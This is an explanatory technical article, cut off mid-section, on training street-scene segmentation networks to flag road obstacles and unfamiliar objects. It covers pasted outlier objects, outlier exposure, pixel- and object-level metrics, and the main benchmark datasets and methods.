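# Pasting outlier objects into street scenes to train detectors of road obstacles and other anomalies

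## Why a street-scene network mislabels unfamiliar objects, and how detectors are tested

Anomaly segmentation is the computer vision task of marking the pixels in an image that show something outside the classes a network has learned to name. Most of the research concerns driving. A network divides a car's camera view into road, pavement, cars, pedestrians and so on, but sometimes the view contains an object that fits none of its classes, such as a pallet that fell off a lorry, or a sheep. In one common remedy, researchers cut objects out of unrelated photographs, paste them into ordinary street scenes and train the network to flag the pasted pixels, in the hope that it will later flag real objects it never saw in training.

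Researchers were studying road debris before they began using pasted objects to train detectors. In *Lost and Found*, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) cited 25,000 crashes a year from road debris in the United States (a figure reported in 2004) and about 150 deaths in 2011 in accidents involving lost hazardous cargo. Their detector compared pairs of stereo images to find surfaces that stood up from the ground, and it picked out obstacles as low as 5 cm from 20 metres away. They argued that ordinary machine learning was poorly suited to the problem because the type of object is unknown by definition. Pasting gets around this objection by supplying examples of unknown objects, or at least of objects that may stand in for them.

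### How a crate becomes road

Semantic segmentation means assigning one class from a fixed list to every pixel of an image. For street scenes the list is usually the 19 evaluation classes of Cityscapes, a dataset of photographs from European cities. At each pixel the network computes 19 raw scores, called logits, one for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{19}$ into probabilities:

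$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The pixel takes the label of the class with the highest probability.

Suppose a wooden crate is on the road, and at a pixel in the middle of it the logits are 8 for road, 5 for car, 4 for pavement and 0 for each of the other sixteen classes. The exponentials are about 2,981, 148 and 55, plus 1 for each of the other sixteen classes, so road gets 2,981 out of 3,200, or 93%. The label map therefore shows road where the crate stands, with a probability that looks like confidence.

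The 93% is only a share, though. The 19 probabilities must add up to one, and with no "none of these" class, all of the crate's probability goes to wrong classes. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. If 6 is subtracted from every logit, so that road has 2, car −1, pavement −2 and the rest −6, road still gets exactly 93%, because the common factor cancels. A pixel with low logits for every class can therefore get as high a top probability as a patch of clean tarmac. Free energy, which is minus the log of the summed exponentials of the logits, does preserve the difference. It is about −8.1 before the subtraction and −2.1 after it, and it is high when no known class scores well.

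Ordinary training does nothing to prevent the error. The usual loss, cross-entropy, raises the probability of the correct class at each labelled pixel. If no labelled pixel shows a crate, the loss does not constrain the logits a crate will produce, and the network labels the crate as whatever its texture and the surrounding asphalt resemble.

Published cases resemble the invented one. Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, showed a tiger on a street to a leading segmentation network of the time, which labelled it "person" with high confidence. Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, gave an example in which small objects on the road were missing from the label map. Networks have since become much better at recognising the classes on their list, but Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation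 in Autonomous Driving*, still describe the closed list as a fundamental limitation that usually shows up as confident errors.

Low confidence is of limited use for finding unfamiliar objects, because confidence also drops elsewhere. Lis and colleagues tried two standard estimates of a network's uncertainty (one randomly switches off parts of the network and measures how much the output varies, the other compares several separately trained networks) and found that both flagged large irrelevant areas. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, observed high anomaly scores along the borders between ordinary classes, such as where a building meets the sky. They proposed using the largest logit instead of the largest probability. Their tentative explanation for why this works better is that two classes split the probability at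 a border, but the larger of their logits can stay the same.

Papers differ on what counts as an anomaly. Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, use the example of a tree that has fallen across a road. The network may label it correctly, because vegetation is a class it knows, but the tree is in the wrong place. They would call it an obstacle and keep "anomaly" for other kinds of abnormality, including an unseen category. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) draws a similar distinction with two tests, one for objects of unknown class anywhere in the scene and one for anything that blocks the road, whatever its class. Shoeb and colleagues reserve "anomaly" for odd members of known classes. Because usage varies, it is safer to speak of inlier pixels, which belong to a class the network learned to name, and outlier pixels, which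 do not.

### The anomaly score map

A detector outputs an anomaly score map, which gives each pixel a number that is higher where the detector takes the pixel for an outlier. The maps that need the least computation come straight from the segmentation network. One minus the largest softmax probability gives the crate pixel a score of 0.07, far too low to flag it as an outlier. The negative of the largest logit is −8 in the first version of the example and −2 in the second, so it does separate a strong response from a weak one.

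Other maps require extra components. Lis and colleagues generated a new image from the label map and trained a second network to find meaningful differences between that image and the original. Where the crate had been labeled as road, the generated image showed bare road, and the mismatch revealed the crate.

A detector turns its score map into a decision by flagging every pixel that scores above a threshold $\delta$. Choosing a good threshold is a separate problem, which most published measures avoid by covering all possible thresholds or by using the correct labels to set one.

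### Outlier exposure

The scores described so far take the network as they find it. Outlier exposure changes the training instead. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced it under that name for whole images (and for text), and the idea is to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[L(f(x),y)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}^{\text{OE}}}\big[L_{\text{OE}}(f(x'))\big].$$

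The left-hand term is the usual loss on normal data. The right-hand term is computed on examples $x'$ from an auxiliary dataset of outliers, and penalises the network for treating them as familiar. For a softmax classifier, the penalty was the cross-entropy to a uniform distribution, which is smallest when every class gets the same probability. With 19 classes, that would be 5.3% each, so if the training generalised to the crate, its score would rise from 0.07 towards 0.95. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in the image experiments, low enough that accuracy on the normal classes hardly fell.

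It worked well on photographs. At a threshold that caught 95% of outliers, a scene classifier wrongly flagged 28.2% of normal images, down from 63.5%. A classifier of the ten everyday classes in CIFAR-10 wrongly flagged 9.5%, down from 34.9%.

Nobody knows in advance which outliers a network will meet in use, so the method depends on the assumption that what the network learns from rejecting auxiliary outliers will carry over to others. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this by keeping the training outliers disjoint from the test outliers. In one case, a classifier of house numbers became better at rejecting emojis after being exposed to ordinary natural photographs during training.

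The same experiments also showed cases where the assumption fails. Images distorted with noise were useless as stand-ins, because the classifier memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and detected new outliers no better than before. The variety of outlier images mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-10 classifier's area under the precision-recall curve was 78.5% with ten classes of outlier images, 85.1% with thirty and 85.3% with fifty. In the text experiments, outliers that could be told apart from normal text by a superficial cue produced weaker detectors, because the network could meet the training objective with that cue and learn little else.

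That last finding matters for street scenes, where the outlier has to be a region inside an otherwise normal image. The common procedure, as Shoeb and colleagues describe it, fine-tunes the network on objects from general photo collections such as COCO or ADE20K, either pasted into driving scenes as cut-outs or shown as complete images. A cut-out has a hard edge, light from the wrong side and a different camera's grain. A network can reduce its loss by learning to detect these easy cues, which a real crate in the road doesn't have. Shoeb and colleagues also worry that the network may overfit to the kinds of object it was shown, and they note that there is little research on how the choice of training outliers affects the result.

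### Measures that count pixels

Most of the scores in this literature are based on precision, the share of flagged pixels that are outliers, and recall, the share of outlier pixels that the detector flags. Lowering the score threshold for flagging a pixel raises recall and usually lowers precision. The precision-recall curve plots one against the other over all thresholds. Average precision (AP, also called AUPRC or AUPR) is the area under that curve, and higher is better. A detector that scores pixels at random gets an AP equal to the share of outliers among the scored pixels, which can be below one per cent on a road scene.

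FPR95 is the share of inlier pixels that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the outlier pixels. A lower score is better. The measure appeals to people concerned with safety because it fixes a high catch rate and shows how many false alarms come with it.

AUROC, the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate, is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen inlier pixel. Random guessing gives 50%. AUROC ignores how rare outliers are, so it can be high here even when a detector performs poorly. In the 2019 experiments of Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues on their simulated test set StreetHazards, the softmax baseline had an AUROC of 87.7% but an AP of only 6.6%. Using the largest logit instead raised the AUROC to 89.3% and the AP to 10.6%. Blum and colleagues left AUROC out of their benchmark because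 they considered the numbers of outlier and inlier pixels too unbalanced for it.

FPR95 can also make a detector look better than it is. A frame of 2048 by 1024 pixels has 2,097,152 pixels. If 0.12% of them are outliers, the share that Chan and colleagues measured in two of the road-obstacle sets, that is about 2,500 pixels, or a square some 50 pixels on a side. A detector with an FPR95 of 5%, which sounds respectable, would catch 95% of those pixels but also wrongly flag about 105,000 normal ones.

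| | Pixels in the frame | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | about 2,500 | about 2,400 (95%) |
| Inlier | about 2,095,000 | about 105,000 (5%) |

A little over 2% of the 107,000 flagged pixels belong to the object. FPR95 would have to fall to about 0.11% for half of the flagged pixels to be correct.

This arithmetic assumes that every pixel of the frame is scored. The actual obstacle sets score only the road, so precision is higher for the same FPR95. Chan and colleagues give the scored inlier area as 15.31% of the frame in one set and 39.08% in the other. An FPR95 of 5% then corresponds to a precision of about 13% in the first and 5.5% in the second. However, a camera on a car still records the pixels outside the road.

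Scores from different papers are not always comparable, even when the measure has the same name, because papers can calculate it differently. Hendrycks, Basart and their co-workers computed each measure image by image and took the mean, because the full set of pixels did not fit in memory. Shoeb and colleagues pool all pixels of a test set before computing the measure. The two procedures can give different scores for the same detector.

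The last metric, mIoU, measures only how well the network labels known classes. For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both the prediction and the ground truth assign to the class by the number that either assigns to it, then averages over the classes. Papers report it, normally on the Cityscapes validation images, to show that learning to flag strange objects has not ruined the network's main job. In tests by Chan and colleagues, retraining with outlier exposure lowered a network's mIoU slightly, from 90.3% to 89.3%.

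### Measures that count objects

Pixel measures favour large objects. In one of Chan and colleagues' test sets, the largest outlier region covers 883,319 pixels and the smallest covers 122, so finding the largest improves a detector's score as much as finding about seven thousand regions the size of the smallest. Their benchmark therefore adds measures that treat every object alike. These measures compare the true components, which are connected patches of outlier pixels, with the components the detector predicts.

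The first is an adjusted overlap, written sIoU. For a true component $k$, let $\hat K(k)$ be all predicted components that touch it, and let $A(k)$ be the pixels of every other true component. Then

$$\text{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap \hat K(k)|}{|(k \cup \hat K(k)) \setminus A(k)|}.$$

Without $A(k)$ this would be the ordinary ratio of intersection to union. The adjustment matters when objects stand close together. If a detector covers two 500-pixel crates and the 10-pixel gap between them with one blob, the ordinary ratio for each crate is 500/1,010, just under half, even though the detector found both crates completely. Removing the other crate's pixels from the union raises each ratio to 500/510, or 98%. Chan and colleagues justify the adjustment on the grounds that a car has to avoid the whole area, and the number of crates in it matters less.

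The second measure, positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of a predicted component's pixels that lie on true outliers.

Both then feed into a count at some threshold $\tau$. A true component counts as found if its sIoU exceeds $\tau$ and as missed otherwise, and a predicted component counts as a false detection if its PPV is $\tau$ or less. The F1 score combines the three counts:

$$F_1(\tau) = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FN} + \text{FP}}$$

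Here TP is the number found, FN the number missed and FP the number of false detections. Mean F1 is the average of F1 over values of $\tau$ from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05.

Suppose a frame contains one crate of 1,000 pixels, and the detector predicts a 1,200-pixel blob that covers 800 of them. The sIoU is 800/1,400, or 0.57, so the crate counts as found at the seven thresholds up to 0.55 and as missed at the remaining four. Mean F1 is 7/11, about 64%. If the detector also predicts two tiny specks elsewhere on the road, the pixel measures barely change, but each speck counts as a false detection at every threshold, and mean F1 drops to 32%.

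Because specks lower the score so much, the benchmark's default procedure deletes some predicted components before counting: those under 500 pixels in the test for unknown objects and those under 50 pixels in the test for road obstacles. For a detector that Chan and colleagues trained with outlier exposure, this deletion raised mean F1 on the obstacle test from 30.3% to 54.2%. The default procedure also chooses the pixel threshold that gives the best pixel-level F1 on the test set itself, which requires correct labels that a car on the road does not have.

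### The test sets

Most of the scores in the literature on pasted outliers come from eight datasets. In the table, "void" means pixels that a dataset's makers excluded from scoring, usually because the pixels fit neither a known class nor a clear outlier.

| Test set | Size | Type of object | Region scored | Real or pasted | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found (2016) | 2,104 labelled frames, about half for testing | 37 types of lost cargo and other small hazards | Road | Real | Pinggera and colleagues |
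| Lost and Found NoKnown (2021) | 1,043 test frames, 1,709 components | The same, without children and bicycles | Road | Real | Chan and colleagues |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found (2019) | 100 public and 275 hidden frames | The same, without children and bicycles | Whole frame except void | Real | Blum and colleagues |
| Fishyscapes Static (2019) | 30 public and 1,000 hidden frames | 12 classes, such as cow, sofa and aeroplane | Whole frame except void | Pasted | Blum and colleagues |
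| Road Anomaly (2019) | 60 images | Animals, rocks, tyres, building equipment | Whole frame | Real, from the web | Lis and colleagues |
| RoadAnomaly21 (2021) | 100 test images, 262 components | 26 types, mainly animals and unusual vehicles | Whole frame except void | Real, from the web | Chan and colleagues |
| RoadObstacle21 (2021) | 327 test images, 388 components | 31 types, such as stuffed toys and tree stumps | Road | Real | Chan and colleagues |
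| StreetHazards (2019) | 1,500 test frames | 250 three-dimensional models | Whole frame | Neither: rendered in a simulator | Hendrycks and colleagues |

The original description of Lost and Found lists 1,068 test frames and 37 types of object, but later work counts 1,203 frames, and *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023) gives 42 types. NoKnown exists because Lost and Found treats children and bicycles as hazards, although Cityscapes contains plenty of both and a network trained on it should not flag them as unknown. RoadAnomaly21 is a cleaned and enlarged successor to Road Anomaly, with 68 new pictures, so the two are not independent tests.

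A detector's score can depend heavily on which part of the image is scored. Pinggera and colleagues labelled the obstacles and, roughly, the free road in front of the car. Blum and colleagues thought this too easy, because objects differ so clearly from road in texture, so they labelled the rest of the frame as well for their version. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) reports results on Lost and Found for both regions, using one detector trained without any outliers. On the road region, it had an AP of 87.46% and an FPR95 of 1.81%. On the full frame, it had an AP of 0.20%, hardly better than random scores would get, and an FPR95 of 70.49%.

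The second pair of numbers probably overstates the failure. De Martino and colleagues treat the set as completely labelled, but Chan and colleagues and Blum and colleagues both report that the original has labels only for the obstacles and the road. An unfamiliar object beside the road then counts as normal, and a detector that correctly flags it loses points. Lis and colleagues had the same problem in 2019, when their detector flagged a rubbish bin that the annotators had left unmarked. They too found the road alone easier than the entire scene, so the drop is real, though its size is partly due to missing labels.

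The datasets also differ in their share of outlier pixels, which is 13.83% in RoadAnomaly21 and 0.12% in RoadObstacle21. The share is high in RoadAnomaly21 because people who photograph an elephant on a road tend to make it the subject of the picture. Random scores would give an AP of about 14% on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.3% on RoadObstacle21, so the same AP is a much greater achievement on RoadObstacle21.

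The age of these test sets is another concern. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (July 2026) still compares detectors on the two Fishyscapes sets, the two from Chan and colleagues, and Road Anomaly. *ClimaOoD* (2025) criticises the existing sets as too small and, for Lost and Found and Fishyscapes in particular, mostly limited to cities in clear weather. Lost and Found also has less variety than its frame count suggests, because it takes every tenth frame from video and many of them show nearly the same scene. RoadObstacle21 has fewer but more varied images, plus 85 taken at night and in extreme weather that Chan and colleagues left out of their main results. They also state that their benchmark cannot certify a system as fit for the road.

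When labels are published, researchers can tune a method, knowingly or not, to the particular objects in a set, so both Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan keep most of their labels hidden. For SegmentMeIfYouCan, Chan and colleagues release the test images and score the predictions that researchers send in. For Fishyscapes, Blum and colleagues asked for the program itself and ran it on hidden images. They also set up a third collection, Fishyscapes Web, with newly pasted objects from the internet every three months, so that a submitted method would be tested on objects that were not online when its developers finished it.

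Fishyscapes Static needs particular care because Blum and colleagues built it in much the same way that others build training data. They cut objects out of Pascal VOC, a general collection of labelled photographs, and pasted them into Cityscapes scenes at random sizes and positions, with mammals more often in the lower half of the picture and birds and aeroplanes more often in the upper half. They adjusted the objects to match the look of Cityscapes and added artificial fog to some of the backgrounds. A detector trained on pasted outliers is therefore also tested on them. All twelve object classes also occur in COCO, the most common source of training cut-outs, so the detector may have already trained on the same kinds of object. Shoeb and colleagues left the set out of their 2025 survey because it resembles outlier exposure.

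Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues had made a related criticism in 2019, pointing out that light can fall on a pasted object from a different direction than on the street around it. To avoid this, they created StreetHazards by inserting the object models into a driving simulator and rendering the whole scene there, so that object and street share the same light and there is no seam between them. The scenes are unrealistic in other ways. The models include whales, pirate ships and lunar modules, not always at their natural size, and Bogdoll and colleagues note that most of them sit where they have no bearing on the driving. The street is also artificial, and the dataset has its own training images and 12 known classes instead of the 19 in Cityscapes, which makes its scores hard to compare with those from photographs.

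Blum and colleagues foresaw part of the difficulty with Static, so they paired it with Fishyscapes Lost and Found. A method that detects image editing rather than unfamiliar objects would score well on Static and badly on Lost and Found. But a gap between the two scores can have causes other than the pasting, because the real objects in Lost and Found are usually much smaller than the pasted ones and lie in housing estates, industrial areas and car parks that look little like the streets of Cityscapes.

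## Cutting, pasting and labelling the outlier objects

Researchers make training images with pasted outliers in roughly seven steps:

1. Choose an outlier source, the dataset that supplies the objects. COCO, ADE20K and ImageNet are the usual ones.
2. Remove source images that show known classes, such as people and cars.
3. Cut out an object, along its outline if the source provides outlines, or as a rectangle if it provides only bounding boxes.
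4. Resize the object.
5. Paste it into a street scene, usually at a random position.
6. Relabel the pixels it covers as outliers.
7. Mix the new images with untouched street scenes and train on both.

The procedure dates from about 2019 and is still in use. *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies it to COCO objects and the 2,975 Cityscapes training images.

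*FlowCLAS* (2024) gives the paste itself as one equation:

$$I^{\text{mix}} = (1 - M)\odot I^{\text{in}} + M \odot I^{\text{out}}$$

Here $I^{\text{in}}$ is the street scene and $I^{\text{out}}$ is the outlier image, scaled and shifted so that the object lands in its new place. The mask $M$ is 1 on the object and 0 everywhere else, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Every pixel of the result therefore comes entirely from one photograph or entirely from the other, which is why the cut-out has a hard edge. (Some later methods blend the edge or generate the object in place.)

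The mask also supplies the new labels. Suppose a pasted sofa covers 8,000 pixels of road. Those pixels are relabelled as outliers, and the other two million or so keep their Cityscapes labels. If the sofa's pixels kept their road labels, training would teach the network to classify sofas as road, which is the error it is meant to correct. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) tests a milder form of this mistake in a detector that draws boxes around objects. When 2,741 inserted objects were left unlabelled in the training images, they interfered with what the detector learned from the labelled ones.

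Methods vary most in how often they use outliers. *RbA* (2022) pastes an object into each street scene with probability 0.1, and *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023) chooses an outlier image with probability 0.2. Other researchers have used about as many outlier images as street scenes.

### Removing the known classes

A general photo collection contains many people, cars and bicycles. If some of them are labelled as outliers in the training set, the network learns to flag ordinary traffic.

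Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, introduced a filter for COCO images that several later groups adapted. They kept only images that contained no object from the Cityscapes classes and were at least 480 pixels in both height and width, which left 46,751. In each epoch, or pass through the training data, they drew 297 of these at random and added them to the 2,975 Cityscapes images, a ratio of one to ten. They trained for only four epochs, so the network saw at most 1,188 outlier images, about 2.5% of the pool. *RbA* has around 40,000 COCO images left after filtering, but each training run uses the same 300 throughout.

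A filter can also remove the objects that will appear in the test. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021), who introduced the detector PEBAL in *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, report excluding COCO images that show objects found in their validation and test sets. That reduces the overlap with Fishyscapes Static, but similar classes can remain in the training data. Chan and colleagues mention that their test data contains dogs and their training data contains cats, which share some visual features with dogs.

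### Pasted objects against whole foreign images

The simplest way to use an outlier source is to show the network whole outlier photographs alongside whole street scenes, without pasting. Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues compared this with pasting in *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift* (2019). Their outliers came from ImageNet-1k, and most of their street scenes came from Vistas, which varies more than Cityscapes in camera, weather and time of day. For the test, they pasted animals from Pascal VOC into the validation images of WildDash, a collection of difficult driving scenes. Each animal covered at least 1% of the image.

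| Street scenes in training | Outlier source | Pasted into scenes? | AP on test animals | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vistas | Whole ImageNet images | No | 2.94% | 43.13% |
| Vistas | Whole ImageNet images | Yes | 45.96% | 43.68% |
| Vistas | ImageNet bounding boxes | Yes | 46.83% | 47.17% |
| Cityscapes | ImageNet bounding boxes | Yes | 13.85% | 11.12% |
| Cityscapes and Vistas | ImageNet bounding boxes | Yes | 53.68% | 47.78% |

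The network in the first row could tell complete street scenes from complete foreign images with an AP above 99%. But every pixel of a training image had the same correct answer, so the network could do well in training by classifying the image as a whole. Its training images contained no borders between a street and something foreign, and Bevandić and colleagues consider it unsurprising that it could not locate one.

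The same group repeated the comparison in *Dense open-set recognition based on training with noisy negative images* (2021), averaging over 50 random versions of the test. Without pasting, the AP was 3.5%, and with pasting it was 34.9%, with a spread of 6.8 points. The large difference remains, but the small one in the 2019 table, between whole ImageNet images and bounding boxes, is well within that spread.

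Cropping ImageNet images to the bounding box of the main object before pasting them improved the segmentation of known classes by 3.5 points of mIoU. This is probably because their backgrounds often show vegetation, sky and road, which are all labelled as outlier when the whole image is pasted. Cropping removes most of this background.

Even the boxed objects include some that are not outliers, because ImageNet-1k has classes for taxis and streetcars. Bevandić and colleagues did not filter these out, but relied on correct labels outnumbering the wrong ones. Each training batch contained about as many street scenes as foreign images, so correctly labelled cars and roads were far more common than mislabelled ones. Any given mislabelled taxi also came up rarely, because ImageNet is so much larger than Vistas that the network went through the street scenes 75 times while it went through the boxed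 outliers five times. The network also had a separate output for outliers, so the foreign images did not directly alter the training of its class labels.

The results suggest that this works well enough to make careful cleaning optional, at least with a source as large as ImageNet. There was no run without the taxis and streetcars, so cleaning may still help.

### The street scenes matter too

The choice of background affected AP more than the choice between boxes and whole images. With the same pasted outliers, AP was 13.85% for Cityscapes backgrounds and 46.83% for Vistas backgrounds.

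The Cityscapes network flagged many ordinary WildDash pixels as outliers. It could barely segment the known classes in these images either (mIoU 11.12%), so its low AP is mostly due to unfamiliar cameras, places and weather. An outlier detector learns what is normal from its training backgrounds, and a road in a different country or in heavy rain may differ more from Cityscapes roads than a sofa differs from a car. Bevandić and colleagues concluded that Cityscapes was unsuitable as training data for real-world use.

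Most later work pastes into Cityscapes anyway. This is less risky than it looks from the table, since the network may have already trained on images of other streets. For example, the main network that Tian and colleagues used trained on Vistas before Cityscapes.

### Pasted test objects, and the size of the patches

The jump from 2.94% to 45.96% has the same weakness as scores on Fishyscapes Static, because Bevandić and colleagues pasted the test animals too. The experiment doesn't show whether the detector can recognise animals or only pasted material.

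Their 2021 paper does include real obstacles, in the public part of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, but there it compares pasting with no outlier training at all:

| Training | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers, largest softmax probability as the score | 7.8% | 26.6% |
| Pasted patches, all 5% of the scene | 25.4% | 90.0% |
| Pasted patches, random size from 0.1% to 10% | 36.9% | 20.0% |

Pasting improved detection of real objects, so the network had learned more than how to spot pasted edges. The gain was smaller than on the animals, and it depended on the resizing step. With patches all of one size, AP tripled but FPR95 rose to 90%.

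The patch sizes may explain this. If 5% is a share of the area, a patch in a frame of 2048 by 1024 pixels covers about 105,000 pixels, while the road obstacle in the earlier example covered 2,500. A patch at the bottom of the random range, 0.1%, covers about 2,100 pixels, so only the network with random sizes trained on anything that small. Bevandić and colleagues still found their detector weak on small and distant objects, partly because it makes its predictions at a quarter of the input resolution.

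### Whole COCO images and AnomalyMix

Chan and colleagues added complete COCO images to the training set, without pasting, and trained the network towards equal probabilities for all classes on the outlier pixels. On the Lost and Found test images, AP rose from 46% to 76%. This result is hard to reconcile with the 2.94% that Bevandić and colleagues obtained using whole foreign images.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their different results. COCO comes with object outlines, and *Neural Network Meta Classifier* (Runtas and Petković, 2024) describes Chan and colleagues' method as applying the outlier loss only to pixels inside them, so the network trains on objects in their original surroundings. Chan and colleagues also started from a network already trained on Cityscapes and changed its class probabilities, whereas Bevandić and colleagues ran their comparison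 only on a network with a separate outlier output. The test sets also differed. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the evidence doesn't show that pasting is always necessary.

Tian and colleagues nevertheless gave two reasons to replace whole COCO images with pasted objects. First, nearly all the labelled pixels in the selected COCO images are outliers. The outlier part of the loss is then computed on a single class, with no normal pixels for comparison, which they argue makes training unstable. Second, the outlier images contain no street, so the network learns about outliers without the context of the known classes and may segment those classes less well.

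AnomalyMix cuts objects out of COCO along their labelled outlines, pastes them into Cityscapes scenes and assigns the covered pixels to a 20th class, alongside the 19 known ones. Every outlier image contains both normal and foreign pixels. One object can yield any number of training images because its size and position can vary. AnomalyMix builds on CutMix and on *CutPaste* (2021), which trains defect detectors by pasting patches of normal images as artificial defects.

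Both reasons are plausible, but Tian and colleagues did not test them directly. Every variant in their comparison of PEBAL's components used AnomalyMix. The simplest variant, which had an extra outlier class and was trained for high uncertainty on the pasted objects, scored an AP of 69.02% on Lost and Found. In the same paper, the whole-image method of Chan and colleagues scored 71.23%. The comparison is imperfect because PEBAL's variants retrained only the final block of the network, while the whole-image method retrained all of it. Still, it suggests that the full PEBAL method's score of 78.29% is due more to its loss function than to the pasting.

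The evidence for the second reason is no stronger. PEBAL lost between 0.2 and 0.7 points of mIoU on Cityscapes and the whole-image method lost about one point, but retraining only one block would by itself protect accuracy on the known classes.

### Images with few and many outlier pixels

Runtas and Petković came closer to testing the first reason, although they did not set out to. While reproducing the whole-image method, they noticed that COCO images seemed more useful for training when the objects in them stood apart from each other and had clear boundaries. These properties are hard to measure, so they used the share of labelled outlier pixels as a stand-in and trained on two separate subsets of the filtered COCO images.

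| COCO images in training | Lost and Found AP | Lost and Found FPR95 | Fishyscapes Static AP | Fishyscapes Static FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 35% | 25% | 19% |
| All filtered images | 75% | 15% | 64% | 17% |
| At most 20% outlier pixels | 78% | 9% | 73% | 12% |
| At least 80% outlier pixels | 48% | 13% | 25% | 31% |

Training on images almost filled by outliers barely changed AP on either test set. Training on images in which the outlier covered at most a fifth of the picture worked better than using the whole pool. This fits the argument for AnomalyMix, since a pasted object also takes up a small part of its image and has a border all the way round.

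The table gives only the best model from repeated training runs, with no spread, so the three-point advantage over the full pool on Lost and Found may be luck. The 30-point gap between the two subsets is less likely to be luck, but its cause is less certain, because a picture filled by one object probably also differs from the others in what it shows and how close the camera was. Using the images full of outliers still cut FPR95 on Lost and Found from 35% to 13%, but raised it on Static.

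### How much variety the source needs

For whole images, Hendrycks and colleagues found that outlier variety mattered a good deal. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) still describes outlier exposure as depending on how varied and relevant the outlier dataset is. The experiments with PEBAL suggest a weaker dependence.

Tian and colleagues trained PEBAL on random selections of COCO's 80 classes and averaged the results over six random seeds. They then kept all the classes and reduced the number of outlier images.

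| Outliers in training | Fishyscapes Lost and Found AP | Fishyscapes Static AP |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of classes (one class) | 53.57 ± 3.74% | 85.84 ± 1.01% |
| 10% of classes | 55.14 ± 3.02% | 91.37 ± 1.28% |
| 25% of classes | 55.48 ± 3.32% | 91.28 ± 1.94% |
| 75% of classes | 57.86 ± 2.83% | 91.85 ± 0.56% |
| All classes, 5% of images | 54.32 ± 1.89% | 89.11 ± 1.52% |
| All classes, 50% of images | 57.34 ± 1.19% | 91.29 ± 0.92% |

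On the real obstacles, increasing the number of classes from one to sixty raised AP by about four points, not much more than the spread between seeds. On the pasted objects of Static, AP rose by more than five points from one class to eight, then levelled off. Some of the single classes were objects unlikely to be found on a road, such as dining tables, laptops and clocks.

A network trained only on pasted clocks seems to learn more than how to detect pasting, since it also improves on Lost and Found, where the obstacles were really on the road. Free energy from a network with no outlier training had an AP of 16.05% on those images, and training with a single pasted class raised the AP to more than 50%. Apparently much of what the network learns is a tighter boundary around the known classes, which almost any foreign object can help it learn.

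But Fishyscapes is an easy test of this, because one of its sets has a narrow range of small obstacles and the other has COCO-like objects. Tian and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on Road Anomaly, which is more varied and where a narrow outlier source would be most likely to hurt performance. They acknowledge that PEBAL is less effective on that dataset.

### Regions that Cityscapes leaves unlabelled

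Outlining objects by hand takes a lot of work. An alternative is to take outliers from the street scenes themselves. Cityscapes has a void class for regions that fit none of its 19 training classes. Ordinary training ignores these pixels, but they can be used as outliers without further labelling.

Chan and colleagues tried this before they turned to COCO. The retrained network became better at finding void regions in Cityscapes images it had not seen, but its AP on Lost and Found fell by 29 points to 17%. Uncertainty rose on the obstacles, as intended, but it also rose on many normal pixels, and these false alarms far outnumbered the correct detections.

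They attribute this to the void regions, which have too little variety and are too specific to Cityscapes, so the network learns what this dataset leaves out. Bevandić and colleagues had avoided the void class because many of its pixels show known classes.

This damage can be avoided. *Self-Supervised Likelihood Estimation with Energy Guidance for Anomaly Segmentation in Urban Scenes* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2023) also trained on void pixels, but left the segmentation network unchanged and added a small separate output. On the public Fishyscapes Lost and Found images, its AP was 47.3%, compared with 31.0% for the free energy of the unmodified network. On Road Anomaly, AP rose only from 18.9% to 21.3%, which again suggests that training on void pixels does little to help detect objects unlike those in Cityscapes.

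### SLEEG: street pixels in the wrong place

Tu and colleagues' main method, SLEEG, cuts its outliers from other Cityscapes images. A piece of building façade is out of place in the middle of the road, even though every pixel in it belongs to a known class. They found that a segmentation network's uncertainty about the same patch varies with where it is pasted.

For each training scene, SLEEG crops ten random rectangles from other scenes. In each rectangle, it finds corner points, where the brightness changes sharply in more than one direction, and keeps the smallest convex polygon that contains them all. It then pastes the polygons into the training scene at random positions.

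Random positions cause a problem that foreign objects don't have. A patch of road may land on road, where nothing is wrong with it, and labelling it as an outlier would teach the network to flag road. SLEEG therefore computes the current anomaly score $A$ of every pasted pixel and looks for the threshold that splits them into two groups with the least variation inside each:

$$\eta^* = \arg\min_\eta \Big[\operatorname{Var}(A \mid A \ge \eta) + \operatorname{Var}(A \mid A < \eta)\Big]$$

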